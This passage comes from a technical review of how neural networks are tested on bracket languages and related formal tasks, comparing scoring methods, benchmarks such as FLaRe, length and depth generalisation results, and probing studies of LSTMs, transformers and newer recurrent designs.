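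The researchers attribute the hybrids' gains to the nonlinear update, which they think adds state tracking while attention handles retrieval. The evidence for this is mixed. Replacing one Gated DeltaNet layer in the larger hybrid with M²RNN raised the average score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, from 23.1 to 30.4, and slowed training by no more than 6%. The same replacement in the Mamba-2 hybrid lowered the score from 18.8 to 13.1, although Mamba-2 tracks state less well than Gated DeltaNet and so should have had more to gain.

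## Choosing the prediction task and the score

The experiments described so far scored their networks differently. Hewitt and colleagues scored only predictions of closing brackets, Bhattamishra and colleagues required the right set of legal next symbols at every step, and Weiss and colleagues had their networks accept or reject whole strings. The same network can pass one of these tests and fail another, because the tasks require different amounts of memory and differ in how much they reward guessing.

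### Four tasks for the same prefix

Suppose a network has read `(([()` in a language with five types of bracket. Two round brackets and a square one are still open. The next symbol can be any of the five opening brackets or `]`, so there are six legal continuations. Four common tasks treat this prefix as follows:

| Task | Right answer | Score for guessing | Score for a perfect network |
|---|---|---|---|
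| Next symbol | whichever symbol comes next | 9% | 17%, if all six are equally likely |
| Closing bracket only | `]` | 20% | 100% |
| Set of legal next symbols | the five opening brackets and `]` | at most 17% | 100% |
| Recognition of the whole string | not in the language | 50%, if half the strings are legal | 100% |

Accuracy at predicting the next symbol is hard to interpret. There are 11 possible symbols, including one for the end of the string, so a random guess is right 9% of the time. Bernardy, who gives this example, puts the best possible score at about 17%, or one in six, since six symbols are legal at each point. But those six are not equally likely in complete strings. Half the symbols in a balanced string are closing brackets, so a network that always predicts the legal closing bracket is right about half the time. A network that always predicts `(` also always makes a legal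 prediction, but it scores only about 10%.

Perplexity depends on the probabilities a network assigns, and for an artificial language one can calculate the lowest value any model could reach. Skachkova, Trost and colleagues (2018), in *Closing Brackets with Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for random bracket strings. In one test with four types of bracket, the limit was 3.334. Their GRUs averaged 3.396 and their LSTMs 3.401, so by this measure both look nearly perfect, with the GRU slightly ahead. But when the networks had to close the last bracket of each string, the GRU's error rate was 0.41%, about 20 times the LSTM's 0.02%. Occasional memory errors hardly affect the perplexity because most of the uncertainty in such strings comes from the random choice of opening brackets, which no network can predict.

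Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) that the probabilities also change with string length. After five opening brackets, a string of ten symbols can only continue with closing brackets, but a string of 100 is quite likely to continue with another opening one. A network trained on short strings therefore learns probabilities that are wrong for long ones, even if it has learned the rules of the language perfectly.

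The other three tasks have a definite right answer. Guessing the closing bracket gives 20% accuracy, but a network that remembers only the last symbol can score much higher, because so many brackets in random strings close right after they open.

To predict the set of legal next symbols, the network makes 11 yes-or-no decisions. If it always marks the five opening brackets as legal and everything else as illegal, it gets ten of the 11 right, or 91%, without any memory. A fair score therefore counts a set as correct only if all 11 decisions are right. Under this score, a network that always marks the opening brackets as legal and picks one other symbol at random has a one in six chance of getting the set right. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* goes further and counts a string as correct only if the predicted set is right at every step.

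The difficulty of a recognition task depends on which illegal strings the network must reject. The prefix `(([()` is illegal as a complete string, but a network can reject it just by checking whether its length is odd. The string `(([()))]` is much harder to reject, because even keeping a separate count for each type of bracket would not reveal the mistake.

### Why the last bracket is too easy

Skachkova and colleagues trained networks to predict every symbol of 131,072 balanced strings, then removed the last bracket from 10,000 new strings and had the networks supply it. The LSTM supplied the correct bracket at least 99.96% of the time in all six versions of the test, which varied the number of bracket types and the average string length.

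Yu, Vu and Kuhn (2019), in *Learning the Dyck Language with Attention-based Seq2Seq Models*, object that this task has a shortcut. When only the last symbol of a balanced string is missing, only one bracket is still open, and it is the one that opened most recently at depth zero. A network needs just a depth counter and the memory of that one bracket. For the string `( ) [ ( [ ] ) ( )`, they change as follows:

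| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `[` | `(` | `[` | `]` | `)` | `(` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Remembered bracket | `(` | `(` | `[` | `[` | `[` | `[` | `[` | `[` | `[` |

The missing symbol is `]`. The network never has to store the three brackets that open inside the outer square bracket, so the test cannot show whether it can store them.

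*Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* describes another shortcut, counting the unclosed brackets of each type and closing the type whose count is not zero. With two types of bracket, even a single bit of memory is enough for a perfect score at any length and depth. A balanced string contains an even number of square brackets, so if the number is odd when one symbol is missing, that symbol must be square.

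Skachkova and colleagues' networks had learned to predict every symbol, so their training did not particularly favor a rule that works only at the end of a string. The networks may have stored all the open brackets, but a network using that rule would have scored just as well.

Yu and colleagues instead had networks predict the next closing bracket after a prefix of up to 100 symbols, usually with several brackets still open. They excluded prefixes ending in an opening bracket from the test, because the last symbol determines the answer. This blocks the shortcut, but the answer still depends only on the top of the stack. They therefore also had some networks output all the closing brackets needed to complete the string, such as `]))` for `(([()`.

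These networks read the prefix with an LSTM of 50 units in each direction. On prefixes like those in training, a network without attention predicted the next closing bracket correctly 96.3% of the time but completed only 82.1% of the strings. With attention, which gave it access to the states for individual symbols, these figures were 99.9% and 97.8%.

Results on the two tasks differed much more on deeper strings. When the test included prefixes up to three times as deep as any in training, the network with attention still predicted the next closing bracket reliably, but its errors in completing strings rose steeply beyond the training depth. In one example, a network trained to depth ten had to close 20 brackets and got the first nine right. The next-bracket score alone would have suggested that the network could handle the new depths.

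### How averages mislead

A network that gets 99% of symbols right sounds nearly perfect. If its errors are independent, the share of 100-symbol strings it gets entirely right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Errors are rarely independent, though. At the same accuracy per symbol, no string would be fully correct if every string had one error, and 99% would be if all the errors fell in one string in a hundred.

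A whole-string score is strict, but it falls as strings get longer even if accuracy per symbol stays the same. If a network predicts each symbol with 99.9% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets 90% of 100-symbol strings right but only 61% of 500-symbol strings. A lower score on longer strings therefore doesn't prove that the network has more trouble with longer dependencies, since it may only have had more chances to make a mistake.

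In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, LSTMs without added memory got an average of 52% of the Dyck-2 training strings right, and 1.4% of strings with 52 to 100 symbols. If errors were independent, a network could be right at 94% of steps and still score this low on strings of 75 symbols. The networks also had only eight hidden units and were trained for only three passes over 5,000 strings. By the same score, Bhattamishra and colleagues' LSTMs got 75.1% of strings of these lengths right.

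One has to break the score down to find out what a network has trouble remembering, and the results of Skachkova and colleagues show why distance matters. With four types of bracket and the same sampler as in the perplexity comparison above, the simple recurrent network closed 96.6% of last brackets correctly. It made no errors on strings of up to eight symbols, but got every answer wrong when the last bracket and its partner spanned more than 90 symbols, including themselves. This failure barely affects the average because long strings are rare. By the sampler's probabilities, three quarters of the strings have at most eight symbols, and fewer than 20 in 10,000 have more than 90. The GRU did well up to about 20 symbols, and the LSTM was almost perfect at every length.

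Giving every distance the same weight, as Hewitt and colleagues did, avoids this problem. But distances with few examples then strongly influence the average, so the number of examples at each distance matters too.

Testing nesting depth can reveal failures that testing distance does not. Two of the networks that Yu and colleagues trained had almost the same accuracy on familiar prefixes, 96.4% and 96.3%. Beyond the training range, the network that predicted only the next closing bracket did worse with long distances and with deep nesting between a bracket and its partner, while the network that wrote out all the closing brackets did worse when many brackets were open at once.

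The depth at the moment of prediction can also be misleading. Three of the four networks tested made more errors even at shallow points if the string had earlier gone deeper than the training strings. The deep part had apparently damaged the hidden state, and the networks did not recover after those brackets closed. A breakdown by current depth alone would count these as shallow errors, so the greatest depth reached so far should also be recorded.

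Bernardy reports accuracy by position in the string, which works because his test strings follow a template in which the outer brackets close at known positions. In random strings, the same position can involve a short dependency in one string and a long one in another.

### The FLaRe benchmark

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* argues for testing recognition directly. Formal language theory defines classes of languages by the machines that accept or reject their strings. Predicting next symbols or turning one string into another is only informally related to recognition, so results on those tasks are weaker evidence about which classes of languages a network can recognize. The paper's benchmark, FLaRe, therefore has networks classify whole strings as inside or outside a language, for each of 18 languages.

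Each language has a training set of 10,000 strings with at most 40 symbols and a test set of 5,010 strings with up to 500. About half of the strings are legal. Half of the illegal ones are random sequences, which are usually easy to reject. To make each of the other illegal strings, the program takes a legal string and randomly inserts, deletes or replaces symbols. It makes one edit half of the time, two a quarter of the time, three an eighth, and so on, and tries again if the result is still legal. The method needs only a way to sample legal strings and a way to check membership, so it works for many languages without anyone designing illegal strings for each.

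The edited strings make the test harder. On Dyck-(2,3), a transformer did worst on illegal strings that were one or two edits away from a legal one.

The researchers trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, each with five layers and about 64,000 parameters. They used two validation sets to decide when to lower the learning rate, when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. The first contains strings of up to 40 symbols, like the training set, and tests which rule a type of network tends to adopt when nothing in the data favours rules that work on longer strings. The second contains strings of up to 80 symbols, which favours versions that generalise, and is meant to test whether the network can reach a general solution at all.

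The table gives accuracy on the test set in percent. The first number in each cell is the average of ten runs with the short validation set, and the second is the best of 40 runs with the long one:

| Language | Simple network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2,3) | 95 / 100 | 91 / 98 | 70 / 82 |
| Reversal, with a marker in the middle | 70 / 95 | 74 / 95 | 64 / 87 |
| Reversal, without a marker | 72 / 81 | 76 / 88 | 58 / 63 |
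| Copying, with a marker | 76 / 95 | 69 / 95 | 63 / 86 |

The second number is always higher, partly because validation used longer strings and partly because it is the best of many runs instead of an average. A low second number does not prove that the network can't solve the task, because training still used only short strings and all 40 runs may miss a set of weights that would solve it.

### What a network can score by checking only the format

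A calculation from FLaRe's editing rule shows that a network could score 95% on reversal and copying without remembering any of the word. The recurrent networks' score of 95% on these tasks therefore doesn't show that they remembered most of it.

Every legal string in these two languages has an odd length and contains exactly one marker. A network that checks only these two properties accepts all legal strings and rejects almost all random ones. It also rejects most illegal strings made by a single edit. Insertions and deletions make the length even, and half of all replacements turn a 0 or 1 into a second marker, so only one in six of these strings is accepted. When strings with several edits are included, the network accepts about one in five. Edited strings make up a quarter of the test, so the network is wrong on about 5% of all strings and scores 95%, the same as the best recurrent networks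 in both languages. A network that checks only for a single marker scores about 86%, close to the transformer's best results.

For reversal without a marker, checking only that the length is even gives a score of about 77%. The ten LSTMs trained with the short validation set averaged 76%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

Even Dyck-(2,3) has this problem. Suppose a network tracks the nesting depth, checks that it stays between zero and three and ends at zero, and ignores the difference between round and square brackets. The only single edit it misses is the replacement of a bracket with one of the other type that faces the same way, which is one edit in nine. With several edits, some changes can cancel out, but the network would still score about 98%. The LSTM's best score is therefore no evidence that it remembered the type of any bracket. The simple network's best score,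 which rounds to 100%, is higher than a network that only tracks depth can reach.

A matching score does not prove that a network used the check, but the errors the researchers examined in other languages also suggest it. In one language, each string lists moves around a ring of five positions and ends with the final position. The best score was 93% for all three types of network, and all three had trouble with strings that had the right format but the wrong last digit. In binary addition, the recurrent networks' only errors were accepting correctly formatted sums with the wrong result.

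The usual correction for guessing does not solve this. Altabaa and colleagues adjust the accuracy $a$ on many of their tasks for the accuracy $b$ expected by chance:

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

With $b$ = 50%, a score of 95% becomes 90%, which is their threshold for calling a task solved. Setting $b$ to the score of the best rule that does not use the memory being tested would be more informative. The best recurrent networks would then score about zero on reversal and copying in FLaRe.

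### Recognition compared with writing out the answer

Delétang and colleagues deliberately avoided recognition because, they argue, there is no general way to construct a finite set of illegal strings sufficient to teach a network the language. Instead, their networks read a string and write out another, such as the same string reversed. The machines that can do this have the same kinds of memory as those that recognise languages, so the researchers consider the two tasks interchangeable for their purpose. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* objects that this gives a hierarchy of functions, which is less well understood than the hierarchy of languages.

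The study trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols for training and of 41 to 500 for testing. The score is the share of output symbols that are right, averaged over all test lengths, for the best of ten runs. Since the words contain only two different symbols, guessing gets 50%:

| Task | Simple network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the word in reverse | 62.0% | 60.9% | 62.3% |
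| Writing the word twice | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% |

A simple network with an added stack scored 100% on reversal, and one with an added memory tape scored 100% on both tasks, so both tasks are learnable from such short strings.

The format of the answer provides no clues to its content here, so these low scores are easier to interpret than the 95% in FLaRe. However, they are still averages. Suppose a network wrote the last 40 symbols of every word correctly in reverse and guessed the rest. Over lengths from 41 to 500, it would average 60.9%, which is exactly the LSTM's score. The match may be a coincidence, but the example shows that a network could have perfect memory over the whole training range and still score not far above chance. The same network would score close to zero if only entirely correct strings counted.

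The two studies rank the networks differently on several tasks. In copying, the LSTM did better than the simple network at writing out the word, but in FLaRe the simple network averaged 76% and the LSTM 69%. This reversal means little, since the ten runs behind each average had a standard deviation of 15 points. The studies also used different networks, so the choice of task may not be what changed the ranking. Delétang and colleagues used a single recurrent layer with 256 units, while the FLaRe networks had five layers and used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

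Another disagreement depends on how the researchers combined the runs. Both studies include the task of deciding whether the first and last symbols of a string are the same, which is a pure test of distance. According to *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Delétang and colleagues found that recurrent networks excel at this task and transformers struggle. The FLaRe averages show the opposite, with 60% for the simple recurrent network, 83% for the LSTM and 99% for the transformer. But in the best runs, all three types of network score at least 96% in both studies. Evidently all three can learn the task, and the studies disagree about how reliably they do so.

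### The case for sets of legal next symbols

Predicting the set of legal next symbols avoids the need to design illegal strings, because every set rules some out. With five types of bracket, each set excludes five of the 11 symbols. A legal string of 100 symbols has 101 such sets, counting the one before the first symbol, so it tests whether the network excludes 505 illegal continuations. A network cannot pass by checking only the format, because at every step it must exclude the closing brackets of the wrong type. Unlike the probabilities of the next symbol, the legal set after a given prefix also does not depend on the length of the whole string.

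If a network correctly predicts the set of legal next symbols at every step, it can be used to recognise the language. An outside program reads the string along with the network, rejects it at the first symbol that is not in the predicted set, and accepts it if the network predicts that the string can end after the last symbol. Because the program keeps track of mistakes, the network has less to do than a true recogniser. This is useful when the aim is only to test whether the network can remember open brackets.

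Predicting the set of legal next symbols also gives the network more information in training. After each symbol of a Dyck string, the correct set shows which bracket is on top of the stack, while a recogniser receives only one bit per string. The extra information does not always help, though. The FLaRe experiments trained some networks to predict the legal sets as well as to classify strings. The added prediction task was crucial for the simple network when it had to compare the first and last symbols, but across all languages and networks, training on classification alone most often worked best.

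For nested brackets, predicting the set of legal next symbols is the safer task for testing what a network remembers, provided the results are broken down by distance and depth. Recognition is the right task for a claim about language classes, but its illegal strings should include many that pass every simple check. One way to make them is to swap two closing brackets of different types in a legal string. For example, `( [ ] )` becomes `( [ ) ]`, which has the same length, the same nesting depth at every position and the same number of each symbol.

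## Testing on longer distances and deeper bracket nesting

A network that scores well on strings like those in training may have learned the general rule, or only an approximation that works on short or shallow strings. To find out which, researchers also test it on strings with longer distances or deeper nesting than in training. LSTMs have mostly done well on strings two or three times as long as those in training when the nesting was no deeper, but they have done much worse on deeper nesting.

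### Counting beyond the training range

The first successes came from languages that need only counters. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, Gers and Schmidhuber reported what they believed were the first recurrent networks to learn $a^n b^n c^n$. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) reports that in Gers and Schmidhuber's 2001 experiments, an LSTM trained on $a^n b^n$ up to $n = 30$ remained correct up to $n = 1{,}000$, and one trained on $a^n b^n c^n$ up to $n = 40$ remained correct up to $n = 500$.

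How far a network can count depends heavily on how it was trained. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, trained LSTMs on only the ten shortest strings of $a^n b^n c^n$. With ordinary gradient descent, the networks were correct up to $n = 28$ on average. With a Kalman filter, which uses information from all earlier training steps in each weight update, the same kind of network averaged 434, and one run reached 10,000, the highest value tested. The ten strings and the network were evidently sufficient for much longer counts, so the training method limited the networks trained with gradient descent.

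The trained networks generally used two counters, like the machine that Merrill describes, but each counted up in slightly smaller steps than it counted down. A simple model shows why such a counter eventually fails. Suppose it adds 1 for every *a*, subtracts $1+\delta$ for every *b*, and treats the count as complete when it reaches zero or less. After $n$ *a*'s and $n-1$ *b*'s, with one *b* still missing, it holds

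$$n - (n-1)(1+\delta) = 1 - (n-1)\delta.$$

This must be positive, so the counter works only while $n-1 < 1/\delta$. A mismatch of 1% between the steps allows counts up to 100, and a mismatch of 0.1% allows counts up to 1,000. Training strings with $n$ up to 10 only require $\delta$ to be below about 0.11, so a network can fit all of them and still fail at slightly larger $n$.

In $a^n b^n c^n$, each counter goes up once and down once. Dyck-1 is more demanding because the count can change direction at any time. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained small one-layer networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. They also used languages that interleave several kinds of bracket. In these, each kind must balance on its own, but different kinds may cross, so `( [ ) ]` is legal. The table gives the median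 share of long strings on which a network predicted the right set of next symbols at every step, over ten runs:

| Language | Memory needed | Simple network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | one count | 7.19% | 84.38% | 100% |
| Two kinds, interleaved | two counts | 2.75% | 93.12% | 99.35% |
| Six kinds, interleaved | six counts | 0.15% | 85.14% | 98.14% |
| Dyck-2 | a stack | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

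An LSTM with one hidden unit was enough for Dyck-1. In an LSTM with eight units trained on six kinds of bracket, six units each tracked the count for one kind.

The second and fourth rows differ only in the predictions the networks had to make. Both used networks with four hidden units and strings from the same Dyck-2 grammar. After `( [`, for example, Dyck-2 allows only `]` as the next closing bracket, while the interleaved language also allows `)`. The need to remember the order of the brackets therefore accounts for the LSTM's fall from 99.35% to 0.20%.

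But the LSTMs got a median of only 36% of the Dyck-2 training strings right, so this was not a failure to generalise. Bhattamishra and colleagues later found that LSTMs with as few as eight hidden units could do very well on new Dyck-2 strings of the training lengths, and suggest that their more thorough search for training settings explains the better result. Suzgun and colleagues also trained a four-unit LSTM to supply only the last bracket of a Dyck-2 string. It learned to do this perfectly within a few passes through the data, which confirms that this task is much easier.

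The perfect score on Dyck-1 also covers only strings of up to 100 symbols. Lan and colleagues report that a later study tested longer strings and found that LSTMs made wrong predictions at lengths under 1,000. They rule out numerical precision as the cause, because even 16-bit numbers can hold much larger counts.

Simple networks can count over short ranges if training succeeds. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), five simple networks that were trained on Dyck-1 strings of 16 symbols averaged 98.8% accuracy on strings of 64, while three Mamba networks scored 96%, 96% and 87%. The simple networks in the 2019 study had only three hidden units, and the median run got fewer than half of its training strings right.

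### A longer distance at a familiar depth

To test nesting, Bernardy used five types of bracket and scored only the predictions of closing brackets, which guessing gets right about 20% of the time. He trained each network on 102,400 random strings of at most ten symbols. In strings this short, brackets nest at most five deep, with at most eight symbols between a bracket and its partner.

His distance test put a new pair of brackets around two strings of eight symbols each. The outer brackets had 16 symbols between them, twice the training maximum, but the nesting still went no deeper than five. The LSTM was almost perfect over the first ten positions and never fell below 88% after that. The GRU did better than the LSTM up to position 14 and then dropped sharply. On the last bracket, the only one whose partner was farther away than in training, it did hardly better than guessing. An average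 over all positions would have hidden this, because most of the closing brackets in these strings are at distances from their partners that occurred in training.

A network could still supply the last bracket by counting depth and remembering one bracket, the shortcut that Yu and colleagues describe. Bernardy thought this unlikely, since he had trained the networks to predict every symbol, but he added the second test partly because one cannot be sure how a network behaves without measuring it.

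### Five extra levels

The depth test put five random opening brackets before a familiar string and the matching closing brackets after it. Bernardy reports these closing brackets at positions 14 to 18. The one at 14 closes the innermost added pair, and the one at 18 closes the outermost.

He counts positions 6 to 10 as depths the networks had seen. But five brackets are already open when the familiar string begins, so its first bracket opens at depth six, which no training string could reach. A network can still close many of the brackets inside the familiar string, because their partners are a few symbols back. From position 14 on, it has to use brackets it read before the familiar string began.

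Bernardy ran the test five times for each kind of network and plotted accuracy by position. His descriptions of the curves give the following picture:

| Network | Accuracy in the depth test |
|---|---|
| One LSTM layer, 40 units | lowest at position 15, at about 60%, then rising to nearly 90% near the end |
| One LSTM layer, 160 units | a smoother curve with the same dip around position 15 |
| Two LSTM layers, 40 units each | about the same as one layer, with an even stronger recovery at the end |
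| One GRU layer, 40 units | falls quickly with distance, and is hardly better than guessing at the longest distance |
| One GRU layer, 160 units | a similar decline, with worse results at early positions |
| Two GRU layers, 40 units each | somewhat better overall, but with a sharper drop around position 14 |

Adding units or a second layer made little difference. By Bernardy's formula, going from 40 to 160 units raises the number of weights in an LSTM layer from 8,480 to 110,720. Since this increase made little difference, he rejects the idea that the LSTM beat the GRU simply because it had more weights. Networks that combined one LSTM layer with one GRU layer behaved mostly like whichever layer came first.

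### Why the outermost bracket was easier than the middle ones

The LSTM recovers at the end even though the outermost bracket has the longest distance. According to Bernardy, this is because the LSTM learned to treat this bracket separately, with the same kind of shortcut. It stores the first symbol of the string, counts the open brackets, and uses the stored symbol when the count falls to one. This shortcut doesn't help with the brackets at depths two to five, because to close them the network has to store several types in the right order while further brackets open and close inside them.

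Training on this data favors this strategy. There are 42 balanced arrangements of five bracket pairs, ignoring their types, and in 14 of them the first bracket closes last. The last symbol in a random string of ten therefore matches the first a third of the time. Bernardy did not examine the hidden states to check his explanation, but it fits the curve better than a memory that fades with distance, since fading would have reduced accuracy most on the outermost bracket.

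The LSTM's 60% also probably somewhat overstates how well it would do in normal use. Bernardy saved a version of each network after each of 100 passes through the training data and reported the one with the best accuracy on the test strings. He drew new test strings for every run, which kept him from tuning the design to one particular set, but each reported score was still the best of 100. In normal use, nobody could choose a version this way without already having deeper strings to test on. The GRU's failure is more convincing because none of its 100 versions did well.

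### A network with a built-in stack

Bernardy's own design, a recurrent unit with a stack-like state (RUSS), made no errors in either test. Its hidden state is a list of vectors. At each step, it computes three positive weights that add up to 1 from the current symbol $x_t$ and the top of the stack, and uses them to mix three possible new stacks:

$$s_t = a_1\,\mathrm{push}(s_{t-1}, x_t) + a_2\,\mathrm{pop}(s_{t-1}) + a_3\,s_{t-1}$$

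If $a_1$ is close to 1, the current symbol goes on top of the stack. If $a_2$ is close to 1, the top item disappears. Mixing the three results instead of choosing one lets gradient descent adjust the weights.

With Bernardy's input vectors of 12 numbers, this unit has only 75 weights to learn, whatever the size of the stack. One could therefore train it with a small stack and test it with a larger one, which is impossible with an LSTM. With fewer than ten places in the stack, the unit sometimes failed on the last bracket of the most deeply nested strings, but ten places were enough for the whole test.

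The training strings therefore contained enough information to learn a rule that works at new depths, but the LSTM learned something less general from the same strings. However, RUSS has stack operations built in and has to learn only when to use them, so its success is no evidence that a general-purpose network could discover them. Learning to use the stack was also not always easy. When Bernardy placed RUSS on top of a GRU layer, accuracy ranged from perfect to not much better than that of the GRU alone.

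### Changing length and depth one at a time

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the two difficulties more directly by testing LSTMs on longer strings with no limit on depth, longer strings with nesting capped at ten levels, and more deeply nested strings of lengths seen in training.

The table gives the scores for the first two conditions, in which the training strings had up to 50 symbols. As in the 2019 study, a string counts as correct only if every prediction in it is right.

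| Language | No cap, 2–50 symbols | No cap, 52–100 | Cap of ten, 2–50 | Cap of ten, 52–100 | Cap of ten, 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 99.5% | 75.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Dyck-3 | 97.3% | 54.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| Dyck-4 | 97.8% | 50.7% | 99.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% |

The cap makes such a difference because the grammar that generates these strings favours deep nesting. By the theory of random trees, the average maximum depth of its strings grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\pi n}$ for $n$ pairs, compared with $\sqrt{\pi n}$ for strings drawn uniformly. This gives about 13 levels at 50 symbols and 18 at 100, although the formula somewhat overestimates the depth of strings this short. Without a cap, doubling the length from 50 to 100 symbols therefore adds about five levels to a typical string.

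The scores also fall between the last two columns, where the cap is the same. If the error rate per symbol had stayed constant, the greater length would have lowered the Dyck-4 score from 95.1% to about 92%, based on the midpoint of each length range. The actual score was 87.0%. For Dyck-2, the same calculation gives 99.3%, but the actual score was 96.0%. The LSTMs therefore made more errors per symbol on longer strings, though this effect was small compared with that of depth.

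The number of bracket types matters too. With the cap in place, the LSTMs got 4% of the longest Dyck-2 strings wrong but 13% of the longest Dyck-4 strings. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead infers that sequence length is Mamba's bottleneck, not the number of types, because Mamba's advantage over a transformer was stable with two, three and four types. But the advantage would also be stable if additional types hurt both networks equally.

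In the third condition, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings up to 15 levels deep and tested them on strings of each depth from 16 to 20. The LSTMs handled some of the new depths, and their accuracy fell gradually with each added level. A network that stored each open bracket in one of 15 fixed slots, as in the construction by Hewitt and colleagues, would have got every string with 16 levels wrong. The gradual decline suggests instead that the LSTMs used an encoding that becomes less reliable as brackets accumulate. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention limited precision and an unstable encoding of the stack as possible causes, but say the exact mechanism is unclear.

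Transformers showed the opposite pattern. They scored 36.3% on the longest capped Dyck-2 strings, compared with 96.0% for the LSTMs, but did somewhat better than the LSTMs on new depths at familiar lengths. A single test on longer, uncapped strings would have mixed these two abilities, and the LSTMs would have ranked first.

These scores, like Bernardy's, come from networks the researchers chose partly by their results outside the training range. They tried about 56 settings for each dataset and averaged the five best. They also stopped training early if a network reached 99% on every set of strings, including the longer or deeper ones. The averages therefore describe what a well-chosen LSTM can do rather than the result of a typical training run.

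### Reading the stack from the hidden state

The LSTMs could still have succeeded on longer strings by using a rule that does not involve storing every open bracket. To find out what the networks stored, Bhattamishra and colleagues used probes, small models that learn to predict a chosen quantity from a network's state.

The first probe, a small network with one layer of 32 units, read the nesting depth from the cell state of an LSTM already trained on Dyck-2. It gave the correct depth at every step of every new string. This shows that the LSTM kept an exact count of open brackets, which the task requires, but the count does not record their types.

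To identify the bracket types, they used ten linear readers, one for each position in the stack. Each predicted whether its position held a round bracket, a square bracket or nothing. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, the readers also worked on strings of 52 to 150 symbols with the same limit of ten nesting levels.

This second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the readers and the LSTM learned together. The training objective was

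$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \tfrac{1}{20} L_{\text{stack}},$$

where the first term measures errors in predicting the next symbols and the second measures errors by the readers. The second term rewards the LSTM for storing the stack in a form that the readers can use. The experiment therefore shows that an LSTM can learn to carry ten brackets in order over three times the training length when training asks for this. It does not establish that an LSTM trained only to predict the next symbols stores them too.

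### From 40 symbols to 100,000

Strings of 150 symbols are short by current standards. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* trains networks on strings of at most 40 symbols, with 30 types of bracket and a depth limit of five, and tests them on much longer ones. After every symbol, the network has to output the bracket that would close the most recent open one, or a star if nothing is open. The paper compares an LSTM, Mamba-2 and a transformer with a new recurrent design, FSRM ("fast-slow recurrent model"). FSRM applies the same block of weights to its state five times for each input symbol, then carries the state forward to the next.

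The tests use random strings of up to 2,560 symbols and strings that follow the template mentioned earlier, in which a few opening brackets never close and one short pair follows another, as in `[ ( ) ( ) ( ) ( )`. The correct answers for this string alternate between `]` and `)`.

On the template, the LSTM, Mamba-2 and the transformer became less accurate soon after the strings passed the training length. FSRM stayed about 80% accurate up to 100,000 symbols, 2,500 times the training length. Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter transformer that the researchers fine-tuned on the same short strings, had dropped to about 50% accuracy at 20,480 symbols.

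Half of the answers on the template are trivial, because they only require closing the bracket that has just opened. The other half all depend on one bracket near the start of the string. A network that remembers only the last symbol therefore scores about 50%, and the fine-tuned transformer had fallen to that level. If FSRM got all the trivial answers right, its overall score of 80% means it got about 60% of the others right. This is far better than the 3% expected from guessing among 30 bracket types, but not reliable.

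The template also tests distance almost in isolation. Several brackets may be open at the start, but only the last one ever affects an answer, so a network needs to remember just one item while it reads the short pairs. A network can therefore do well on the template even if it remembers nothing about the order of the other open brackets.

The random strings test more of the stack, but the researchers also used them to choose the networks. They tried four learning rates for each kind of network and kept the one with the best accuracy on random strings of 1,280 to 2,560 symbols, though they never trained the networks on such strings. The template test is cleaner in this respect because its pattern played no part in the choice.

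Network size does not explain the difference, since FSRM had 1.4 million parameters and the LSTM had 37 million. The kind of recurrent unit may matter less than the repeated updates, because a version of FSRM with an LSTM inside the loop, followed by an extra nonlinear layer, also did well. The plain LSTM's poor result does not contradict the success of the LSTMs that Hewitt and colleagues trained on up to 128 types of bracket. Those LSTMs were trained on as many as 20 million symbols and tested on strings about twice the training length. The plain LSTM was trained on at most 400,000 symbols, and its test strings reached more than 64 times the training length.

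The researchers also trained linear probes to identify each open bracket, this time after freezing the networks so that the probes could not influence what the networks stored. They trained the probes on strings of 10 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 2,560. In FSRM, the probes could still identify the brackets at all five levels. In the other networks, they could mostly identify only the top bracket, or they identified brackets less reliably the longer those brackets had been open.

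Another test kept the lengths at 10 to 40 symbols but raised the maximum depth from five to ten. FSRM's state again retained more of the stack than the states of the other networks. The researchers trained new probes on strings with ten levels, while the networks themselves had been trained on at most five. The test therefore measured what a probe can recover from the state at new depths. It did not measure whether FSRM's own output layer, trained on shallower strings, would also close those brackets correctly.

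## Testing nested agreement between subjects and verbs

Every symbol in a bracket string opens or closes a dependency, but most words in a sentence do neither. In "The dog that the very noisy boys often feed sees the girl", the words *very*, *noisy* and *often* have no grammatical number (singular or plural), and a network must remember the number of each earlier noun while it reads these words. It also has to learn that *dog*, *cat* and *girl* all act as the same type of opening bracket. The task is easier than Bernardy's test with five types of bracket in that a verb has only two forms, so guessing gets half of the verbs right.

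### A grammar with separate settings for nesting and length

Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, built an artificial language with these properties. It has five nouns and five verbs, which can be singular or plural, and five filler words without number. Three rules generate the sentences:

- S → NP VP with probability $1-p_1$, or NP S VP with probability $p_1$
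- NP → noun with probability $1-p_2$, or filler NP with probability $p_2$
- VP → verb with probability $1-p_2$, or filler VP with probability $p_2$

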